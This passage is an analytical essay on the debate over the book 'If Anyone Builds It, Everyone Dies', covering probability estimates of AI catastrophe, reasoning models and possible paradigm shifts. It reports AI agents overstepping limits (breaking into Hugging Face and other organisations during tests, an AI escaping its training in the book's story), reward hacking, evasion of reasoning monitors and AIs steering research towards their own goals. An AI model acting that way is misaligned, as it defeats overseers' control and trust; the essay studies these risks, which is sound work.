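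An incident can, however, raise the probability that an AI is deadly by more than a quiet year lowers it. If the chance of an incident is 10% for a deadly AI and 1% for a harmless one, an incident raises the probability from 50% to 91%, while a quiet year lowers it only to 48%. More quiet years might add little if the same explanation, such as the AIs being too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, accounts for all of them. So people can treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour without contradicting themselves. But they need a reason why a dangerous AI would usually behave well now, and they can't call an incident strong evidence if they would have expected it from a harmless AI too.

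### Does the book's story need a sharp break?

Collier thought the book treats present systems as a poor guide because it assumes, without saying so, that the first dangerous AI will be so different from earlier ones that studying them teaches us nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", which she thought was true only under that assumption. If progress is continuous, she argued, people get more than one shot. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

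Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book deliberately avoids relying on an intelligence explosion. Sable, the AI in its story, can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until after humanity has lost control. Harms compared ASI to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers already know about spacecraft would be relevant, but a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. He argued that gradual progress would let people practise, but only on problems that are probably easier than the real one.

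Harms is right that these are separate matters, since practice can be useful even if the final attempt has to succeed. But once he grants that practice is useful, he can't conclude that the final attempt will fail just because there is only one. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, pointed out in his review of the book that space probes sometimes blow up but often don't.

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument needs a full intelligence explosion, but still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity". In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable thinking for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get around its training and escape. Collier asked why the lessons from earlier models' failures wouldn't help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of those models.

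One commenter answered that the three technical advances behind Sable are about as large as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that safeguards can fail without a larger advance. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The book imagines a similar failure in an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. The alarm might work in both English and Spanish but miss the same thought once the AI thinks in terms of electricity and air pressure.

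This shows how an AI could become more capable in an ordinary way and still get past a safeguard, but not that every safeguard will fail. Collier replied that supervision has also worked in many cases. She thought the record justified being very careful as systems improve, but complained that the book reaches a stronger conclusion by calling the AI's abilities "deep" and the safeguards "shallow".

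Collier and Harms also disagreed about what counts as the first attempt. Harms took the "it" in the book's title to mean a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, so surviving an attack by a weaker AI wouldn't count as experience with "it". Collier doubted that every misaligned superintelligence would be able to take over. For example, an AI might be better than human experts and still need slow, repeated laboratory experiments to make a biological weapon. She expected a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thought the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs respond. If the range is wide, people could learn from systems that resemble the deadly one much more than today's chatbots do.

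### Irrelevant or insufficient

The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection in a short review on X. He thought people should ask whether they can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether they and that AI can do the same for the next one, and so on, rather than whether they can align a strong superintelligence. This plan requires each system to resemble the one before it, but the superintelligence at the end need not resemble a 2025 chatbot. Every step also has to work. If there were ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure were fatal, the chance of getting through them all would be about 60%.

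Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that critics often mistake the book's claim that present work is insufficient for a claim that it is irrelevant. He illustrated the difference with someone who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general eventually becomes able to win. His employer may not learn much about how the general would act then from tests done while he would still lose.

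Bensinger's example is the best answer to the dilemma, because the general stays the same and only his opportunities change. An ASI could closely resemble today's systems and still behave differently once it could win. The example also explains why bad behaviour might be more informative than good. A general who plots a coup he would lose is clearly disloyal, but a general might refrain from plotting only because he knows he would lose.

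The answer has limits, because an employer can learn about a general in other ways, such as reading his letters or staging a fake opportunity for a coup. Bensinger replied that if engineers catch a weak AI wondering whether a coup would succeed, and train it to stop, the fix still has to hold when a coup really would succeed. That is a good reason to worry about the fix, but it doesn't prove the fix will fail.

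Bensinger also doubted that progress would stay smooth. Paul Christiano, who probably did most to popularise the idea of smooth progress, put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30% in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost it. But Bensinger thought that even smooth progress would help only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

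MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient. He included work that people might do with help from nearly human-level AIs, and work they might do in the time gained by restraining those AIs or making deals with them. He put the risk at between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts. His question is hard to answer because judging the work insufficient requires some idea of how much would be enough. Bensinger's main evidence was that researchers today mostly find shallow patches for particular faults. Since this evidence comes from present systems, the faults that researchers have fixed successfully count as evidence too.

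Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less optimistic than MacAskill but agreed that the book doesn't justify its central claim. He thought much weaker claims about the danger were enough to guide most decisions, and that the book emphasised a stronger one. He also told Bensinger that MacAskill's estimate was low because MacAskill was more hopeful about what would happen if AI companies weren't careful, not because he trusted them to be careful.

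Collier also took from Shlegeris's review the point that AI will keep improving until somebody builds ASI, so the world in which that happens will probably look quite different from ours. This lack of resemblance counts against the pessimists. If both the systems and the tools for studying them will have changed, the poor state of alignment research in 2025 is weak evidence about its state when it matters, although the expected change is no evidence that the later tools will be good enough.

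### Which methods the thesis covers

Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone at 2.6%. He got there by estimating the chance of escape at each of five stages:

- There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
- If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that roughly the present methods of training keep them from being catastrophically misaligned.
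- If those methods fail, there is a 70% chance that more sophisticated ones succeed.
- If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the technology down.
- If nobody shuts it down, there is a 20% chance that the AIs can't defeat humanity anyway.

Multiplying the chances of *not* escaping gives $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$.

Harms replied that the book's thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds ASI "with modern methods". On that wording, survival thanks to a new alignment method is no counterexample, since the ASI wouldn't be one that the thesis covers. Harms also said that a ban following a warning would be a way of not building ASI, which is what the book recommends. Bentham's Bulldog's own figures show how much this matters:

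| What the estimate takes for granted | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% |
| Somebody builds ASI | 2.9% |
| Also, no new alignment method rescues them | 9.6% |
| Also, nobody shuts it down after a near miss | 24% |

The last row is closest to the book's thesis. Harms guessed that Yudkowsky's figure for a strong superintelligence built without any alignment breakthrough would be about 99%, though he stressed that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse a number. The real disagreement is therefore between roughly 24% and 99%, and is mostly about whether present training would be good enough. The rest of the gap between 2.6% and 99% comes from where the two writers draw the boundary.

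Neither Bentham's Bulldog nor Harms draws a very clear line between today's methods and later ones. Bentham's Bulldog's list of more sophisticated methods includes reinforcement learning and inspecting an AI's internals, both of which researchers already use. Harms complained that this counted the same methods twice, and suggested merging the two stages into a single 91% chance that some alignment method works. Harms also thought it plausible that several paradigm shifts would come before ASI. He expected that training on people's judgements might come to look as obsolete as writing an AI's goal by hand. If so, the first ASI may not be built with what are now called "modern methods".

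A commenter on Shlegeris's review suggested a more useful test. If researchers have a promising alignment method that every company will adopt by default, then the method is part of the "it" in the book's title, and the researchers have good reason to reject the thesis. If some company won't use the method, it doesn't make that company's ASI any safer. The boundary then depends on what developers will do, which people can at least investigate, rather than on how new a technique must be before it no longer counts as current.

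### From strange drives to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, set out the book's central argument in a talk in December 2025. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. AIs that people build with anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training and testing.
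2. What these AIs most want will be a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what they most want.
4. So if people build superintelligent AIs with such techniques, the AIs will take over and create a basically worthless world.

Carlsmith wasn't sure about the first premise. Natural selection couldn't make early humans care about reproductive fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. An AI that has read a vast amount of human writing has concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so training can at least give it motives based on them. Carlsmith thought having a concept of honesty made an AI more likely to care about honesty, though an AI can understand it without caring about it.

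In the essay on which he based the talk, Carlsmith added that AIs that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. Like Collier, he argued that anyone who learned something from Sydney should also learn from how rare similar cases had been since.

Even so, he found the premise plausible. He showed his audience the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that was deciding whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning kept drifting into phrases about "illusions" and "marinade", and he thought it wasn't crazy to see this as the work of an alien mind that might betray people.

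His main objection was to the step from strange drives to catastrophe. He granted that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible, the result may well be worthless to humans. But he argued that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one they could trust to run the universe, and an AI with quite odd drives could still meet that standard. He compared this to image-recognition programs, which can be reliable enough to use even though they can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, an error no person would make.

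To call an AI alien, on this view, is to predict that it will behave strangely in *some* situations. The argument needs it to behave strangely in the situations that offer it power, and to do so by taking the power. Suppose an AI meets 10,000 such situations and does something strange in one out of every 1,000. If every strange act is an attempt at takeover, there will almost certainly be at least one attempt. If only one strange act in 1,000 is, the chance of any attempt is about 1%. (Both figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

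The calculation treats failures as independent accidents. An AI with a lasting goal might instead look for an opportunity that suited it, so its good behaviour in the other 9,999 cases would not be reassuring. Carlsmith acknowledged a version of this problem: an AI that rejects obvious ways of going rogue may find another that its scruples don't rule out. He called it extremely dangerous to rely on alien AIs to turn down power, although he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

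Harms made a concession on the same point after reading MacAskill's review. He had believed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower humanity would cause a catastrophe. He now thought that an AI close enough to being corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it and switch it off, might not. He still expected companies to be too careless to build one, but that is a different reason for pessimism from the claim that near misses are always fatal.

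### The incidents of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog and Harms had also disagreed about what early signs of danger would look like. Bentham's Bulldog argued that if present training led to catastrophic misalignment, today's AIs would already be considering takeover in their written reasoning, since they aren't clever enough to hide it. Harms didn't expect that yet, because thinking about world domination isn't rewarded in training. He expected AIs to gain resources and avoid limits in small ways, and cited an AI research program that altered its own environment to give itself more time.

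Events in 2026 fitted Harms's expectation better. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

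If ASI resembles these agents, the incidents are bad news. They suggest that training an AI to succeed can produce one that treats the limits of its task as obstacles, as Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. They give less support to Carlsmith's first premise, since wanting to know how a test is scored isn't a strange motive. The many tasks on which agents stay within their limits are also evidence, but they provide little reassurance when the agent had nothing to gain by breaking out.

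If ASI is very different from today's systems, the incidents are weak evidence about its goals, but they still show that people who may build it wrongly believed that agents were isolated. Bensinger had relied on this kind of evidence about developers when he argued that real AI development looks like a chaotic disaster, not like the careful schemes that researchers debate. Such evidence remains relevant when the technology changes if the same companies are working under similar pressures.

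Some of the evidence about developers is encouraging. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If later systems resemble this one, it matters both that the fault persisted in a newer model and that the tests found it. Such tests would be less useful against an AI that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over. If later systems are very different, the decision shows only that a company will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons. Shelving a release also doesn't remove the danger from a model that the company continues to run internally.

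Developers' own ratings of misalignment risk are harder to interpret. Anthropic, for instance, rebuilt its safety policy in February 2026 around documents that include Risk Reports. Developers have an interest in low ratings, but even an honest rating combines how likely a model is to try something harmful with how much harm it could do if it tried. A rating that is low because the model seems well behaved is some evidence about successors that resemble it. But a model can also get a low rating because it is too weak to do much damage, and that is no evidence that an ASI would be safe, however similar the two systems are.

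## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models, rival designs and how soon a new method could come

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which did far better at mathematics than the company's earlier models. OpenAI credited a new kind of training rather than a bigger network. That makes it hard to judge whether earlier forecasts that scaling would stall were right.

### What changed with o1

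By 2022, researchers had found that asking a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of this trick. The new part was the training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the details and, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), neither did the makers of the other leading reasoning models, except for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

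DeepSeek used tasks whose answers a program can check, like the earlier question about filling cups from a kettle. Suppose that a network writes eight attempts at that question, of which two are correct. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

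Here $r_i$ is the reward for one attempt, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation, about 0.43. Correct attempts score about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Gradient descent then makes the word choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these scores. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the network learns nothing. The method therefore needs a network that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason to start with a model that has learned from human text.

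A network can learn to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one version of DeepSeek's R1 model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned this way to give some problems more time and to reconsider its first approach. But its working was hard to read and mixed several languages, because training checked only the answers and did not reward readable working. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first trained the network on tidy examples and then added a reward for keeping to one language, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024 and updated since.

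OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose to 83% when it made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. So o1 could do better with the same weights if it used more computing power on each question. OpenAI found steady gains from both more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, but its charts use a logarithmic scale for computing power, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power.

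Only the scaling reading ever put o1 outside the current paradigm, and that reading has since widened to include models like it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer on human data and then training it further in several stages, with extra thinking time and tools when people use it. It adds that the later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Saying in 2026 that "the current paradigm" will fall short is therefore a bolder claim than it was in 2023.

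Reasoning models affect the extinction argument in two opposite ways. More of their training rewards success, the kind of training that Cotra and the 2025 book blame for unintended goals. OpenAI reported cases in which o1 hacked its reward, scoring well in a way its makers hadn't intended. But o1 also wrote out its reasoning, which OpenAI hoped to monitor for signs of manipulation. OpenAI decided not to train this reasoning to comply with company policy, so that it would keep showing what the model was thinking.

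### What the sceptics think is missing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling will be enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". The best-known sceptics think it won't be, but they disagree about what is missing.

LeCun thinks language models predict the wrong thing. As Transformer explains, he wants a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of the next word or pixel. Such a system could learn from a video of a kettle that it is about to boil without predicting every wisp of steam. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks intelligence comes from trying things and seeing what happens. He still supports scale, and his essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods using a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human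 ideas. Gary Marcus wants to add explicit symbols and rules to deep learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has complained that models generalise much worse than people do. He called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

Several of these complaints are about how much experience a system needs. Transformer's writer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still occasionally drives in circles. If the writer covered 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, Waymo's system has had about 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager learning to drive already has many years of experience seeing and moving. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so if needing this much practice is a fault, it is a fault of deep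 learning more generally, not just chatbots.

Evidence is mixed on whether predicting text can teach a network how the world works. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board, and found that the model had formed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. In a later study, a network learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained streets that could not exist. A network that scores well can therefore have a poor model of the world, though not all do.

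The sceptics' most quoted evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 60% expected human-like thinking to require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. That would be a large departure from the current paradigm even if the term means deep learning in general.

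The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked at companies, as Teun van der Weij noted on LessWrong. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AIs with bodies, and AAAI (2025) warned that this group was self-selected, so the 76% may also come from a self-selected group. The panel behind the survey worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). o1 came out during that period, so some respondents may have counted reasoning models as a current approach and others may not have.

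Experts also have a poor record of picking methods. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013 reposted online in 2025, asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. People could choose more than one. Of those who answered, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks, just as deep learning was taking off. A third chose methods that were then completely unknown. This weakens the 76% as evidence about which method will succeed, though it isn't a reason to ignore it.

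Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist that the investments in scaling seemed misplaced because they came without "comparable efforts to understand what was going on", according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. His complaint would apply equally to any new method nobody understood.

### What the results of 2026 settle

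AI scores rose quickly on some tests that had looked very hard for present systems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. In July the foundation measured 30% for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

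FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI.

These results show that systems built around a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and do very difficult mathematics. They are much weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about *just* scaling, because Astra had a great deal of training beyond predicting text, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also uses a changed architecture. Software outside the network accounts for the 37-point gap between its two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

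The results don't show whether such a system can keep learning on the job, since developers still freeze a model's weights before releasing it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that they do this mostly because of cost, since a company has little reason to build a model that learns for years when it will replace the model in a few months. Another reader replied that the lack of continued learning is the main thing preventing present systems from enormously changing science. High scores on either test also don't show that an AI could found a billion-dollar company alone, which was Byrnes's example of what language models can't do.

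Genewein and colleagues give another reason for caution, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn from concepts that people have already worked out. The researchers think a modern model trained on just as much text, but limited to what people knew before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If so, the rapid rise in test scores might reflect mastery of what humans already know how to state and check, and progress might slow once AIs had to form new concepts.

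No single person in 1600 would have discovered relativity either. It took generations of people with telescopes and clocks, so a fairer comparison would give the model instruments and many colleagues. Genewein and colleagues accept part of this and think a large group of AIs might become superintelligent even if each one stayed near the human level. A revised version of their report lists AI-produced mathematics from 2026, including hundreds of manuscripts and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. These go beyond repeating what people have proved, but a new proof doesn't necessarily need a new concept.

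### Evolving the method or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues agree with the sceptics that present methods are not enough for human-level AI, and say there is a fairly broad consensus on this. They list memory without fixed limits, continual learning and reliable decisions among the missing parts. But because many researchers with access to the largest models are working on these, they class them as *evolutions* of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. Much of the dispute over whether AI needs a new paradigm is therefore about whether the next few improvements would count as one.

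The report describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling, find a new paradigm, combine many AIs into a group, or have AIs improve AI. Only one of these requires a new paradigm, and several could happen at once.

The report estimates scaling by multiplying three yearly rates of growth. Each year, hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need a third as much computing power for the same result. The product is $1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Three years at that rate would give a thousandfold increase. The report leaves open whether the rate will last and how much more capable it would make AI systems.

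The group route could change how AIs behave even if no single AI changed. The report describes a study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and others copied it. Some of the other agents complained, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Someone who had studied one of these agents alone might not have expected the cheating to spread or the boycott to follow.

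Investors are also funding replacements. LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop his approach, with no plans yet to earn revenue. One part of his proposed system would learn to predict the world in abstract terms by watching it. Another would act and learn from the consequences, and could use the first part to predict the result of an action before trying it. A robot using V-JEPA 2, an early version of the predictive part, moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's approach still needs a great deal of data, and video of ordinary tasks is harder to collect than text. The head of Odyssey, another company building models of the world, compared today's world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

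David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build AI that learns by trial and error without human examples, as AlphaZero did. Current reasoning models also learn by trial and error, but they get most of their knowledge from pretraining on human text. Silver's system would have to learn everything by trial and error, so the slow feedback that makes business or war hard to learn would be a problem for it too.

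### A successor within three years?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted for the sake of argument that language models won't be enough and asked how long their replacement would take. He dated modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so the middle estimate for an equally important successor was nine more years. Under the same rule, there was also a fair chance that the successor would come much sooner.

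To see why, suppose a method goes $T$ years without an equally important successor, and we look at it at a random moment in that period. Let $u$ be the fraction of the period that has already passed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The method's age is $a = uT$, and the time left is $a(1-u)/u$. The successor comes within $t$ years if the time left is less than $t$, which is true whenever $u$ is greater than $a/(a+t)$. If knowing the method's age tells us nothing about $u$, the chance is

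$$P = 1 - \frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{t+a}$$

For the transformer, three years gives $3/12$, or 25%. Deep learning was 16 years old, and five years gives $5/21$, or about 24%. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough for AGI think it will take about the same three to five years.

The answer depends heavily on which invention one starts from. These figures apply the same formula to four dates on Alexander's own list:

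| Latest invention of the relevant size | Age in 2026 | Chance of a successor within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before an answer (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

Alexander is right that a sceptic who says AI needs a new paradigm has to choose a row, but he chose the milestones with hindsight. One of his readers gave up an AI doctorate in 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad. People may later decide that the transformer's successor had already appeared in a little-read paper of 2024, or that the transformer was a smaller step than it now seems.

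The formula also uses only the age of the latest method and ignores the gaps between earlier ones. If we instead assume that such inventions come at random, with an average gap of $m$ years, the chance of one within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-t/m}$. Deep learning and the transformer came seven years apart, and using that as the average gap gives 35% within three years. But the average gap from the first neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer was about 20 years, which gives 14%. Alexander's 25% is a reasonable figure between the two, though half that would fit the history about as well.

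2026 also isn't much like a random moment. Alexander thinks that the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers will bring a successor sooner than Lindy's law suggests. He also thinks that companies won't risk a new method while language models keep improving, which would delay a successor. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off. That requires at least one of the proposals to work. His argument that scaling up a new method would be quick is better. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but companies spent much of that time acquiring computing power that they now have.

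AI might also need more than one new invention. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. If two inventions as important as the transformer are missing, and each independently has a 25% chance of being found within three years, the chance of finding both in that time is $0.25^2$, or about 6%. The chance of finding both takes nine years to reach 25%, compared with three years for a single invention. It would take longer still if researchers couldn't start looking for the second until they had the first.

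Even so, two independent inventions would have a 28% chance of both arriving within ten years. Alexander's calculation is a poor way to estimate when AGI will arrive, but it refutes the assumption that needing a new paradigm means AGI won't arrive in our lifetimes.

### A definition by properties

None of this shows how dangerous a successor would be. For that purpose, it makes more sense to define the current paradigm by properties that help people notice and correct a dangerous AI than by architecture. Four seem important:

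1. The AI does most of its difficult reasoning in words that people can read.
2. Most of its knowledge and habits come from human writing.
3. Training it takes so much computing power that only a few organisations can do it.
4. It improves gradually enough for people to study slightly weaker versions first.

An AI could lose all four and still have goals that its makers can neither choose nor read. The extinction argument would then apply to it with more force, even though it had left the current paradigm in this sense. The following judgements compare a reasoning model like o1 with a language model that reasons mostly in unwritten numbers and with the kind of system Silver wants to build:

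| Property | Reasoning model like o1 | Language model with unwritten reasoning | Silver's learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Mostly | No | Probably not |
| Origin in human text | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Heavy need for computing power | Yes | Yes | Probably at first |
| Gradual improvement | Mostly | Probably | Unknown |

Readable reasoning is already becoming less dependable. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before producing any text. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* adds that monitoring worked significantly less well on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

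OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where it had told the model to do so. It found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and said that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. So the evasion finding shows only that people would find it harder to tell if Astra were worse behaved, not that it is.

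It isn't clear that the loops caused the drop. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Astra is still a language model built with deep learning, so the change doesn't matter under either of those readings. It does matter under the definition by properties, though someone would have to decide how much monitoring can fail before the first property no longer holds.

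The second property can weaken even if the architecture stays the same. If Marblestone is right that training on human writing starts a network off near human values, it matters how far later training can move it away from them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of languages shows that rewards for correct answers can quickly change how a model writes, but this is only weak evidence that they change what it values. Silver's learner wouldn't have that human starting point. It might not develop readable language either, unless its engineers gave it a reason to, and without readable language it would lack both of the first two properties.

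The need for computing power depends on the date as well as the method. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for the same result to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train in 2026 would take about 410 of the same chips in 2031. Only the newest and most capable systems would still be out of reach for smaller organisations. A new method could make the need fall much faster, and Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, if it exists, would remove the need for large amounts of computing power at once. Silver's company presumably expects to need a lot of it, given how much money it has raised.

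Gradual improvement is the hardest of the four to judge. OpenAI's models went from 12% to 74% on the olympiad exam between May and September 2024. That looks abrupt, but an intermediate version, o1-preview, scored about 45%. A learner like Silver's might pass through the human range in other subjects as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did at Go, but its engineers could save copies along the way and study them before continuing. Whether they had time to learn anything from the copies would depend partly on the method and partly on how long the company would wait.

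## 2026: AI systems that do AI research, and the systems they would build

Scott Alexander assumed in his estimates that people would invent whatever replaces the transformer. AI systems might do it instead, since by 2026 they were doing a good deal of the research at the leading companies. Suppose a company trains a language model with today's methods and puts thousands of copies to work on AI research. The copies discover a way of building minds that needs neither a transformer nor gradient descent. The company uses it to build an ASI, and everyone dies. Did the 2025 thesis about current techniques come true?

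The wording of the thesis doesn't settle whether it covers this case. The thesis is about an ASI that somebody builds "using" such techniques. The techniques that produced this ASI were new, but today's techniques produced the copies that designed it, and the company would have had no ASI without them. The thesis also has a condition about understanding but doesn't specify whose understanding counts, and the copies might understand their invention thoroughly while no person does.

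### Yes, because the successor has the same faults

One reason to answer yes is that an AI might pass on its own goals. If the company's language model has goals that nobody intended, it has the reason Omohundro gave for protecting them, and designing its replacement would be a very good opportunity to do so. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about automated AI research, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Several people there worried that AIs with unwanted goals could steer the research towards those goals while people supervised it less and less.

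But an AI can do this deliberately only if it knows how to give a successor the goals it wants, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that rogue AIs would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves at some point. A designer that couldn't solve it would build a successor with neither our goals nor its own. Everyone might still die, but the designer's bad goals wouldn't be why, because a well-meaning designer that knew as little could have built the same ASI.

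A better reason to count the new method as part of the current paradigm is that the company had no way to choose the language model's goals, the language model had no way to choose its successor's, and both went ahead anyway. On the grown-not-designed reading, a technique is "current" if its users can't choose the goals of what they build, so the new method qualifies even if every technical detail is different.

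Automated research could also make the ignorance worse. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that an automated researcher trying to make AI more efficient may adopt designs that people can't follow, such as models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. A slightly better score would be enough reason to adopt such a design, even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

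Lermen also estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 words or pieces of words a second, would produce nearly a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million of those, or roughly one part in 10,000, and would have to rely on other AIs to summarise the rest.

Errors can also build up over several generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI checks the next and has a 2% chance of letting a serious fault through. After 20 generations, the chance that at least one fault got through is about 33%. A later generation might catch and report an earlier mistake, but not if the mistake had given that generation a reason to hide it.

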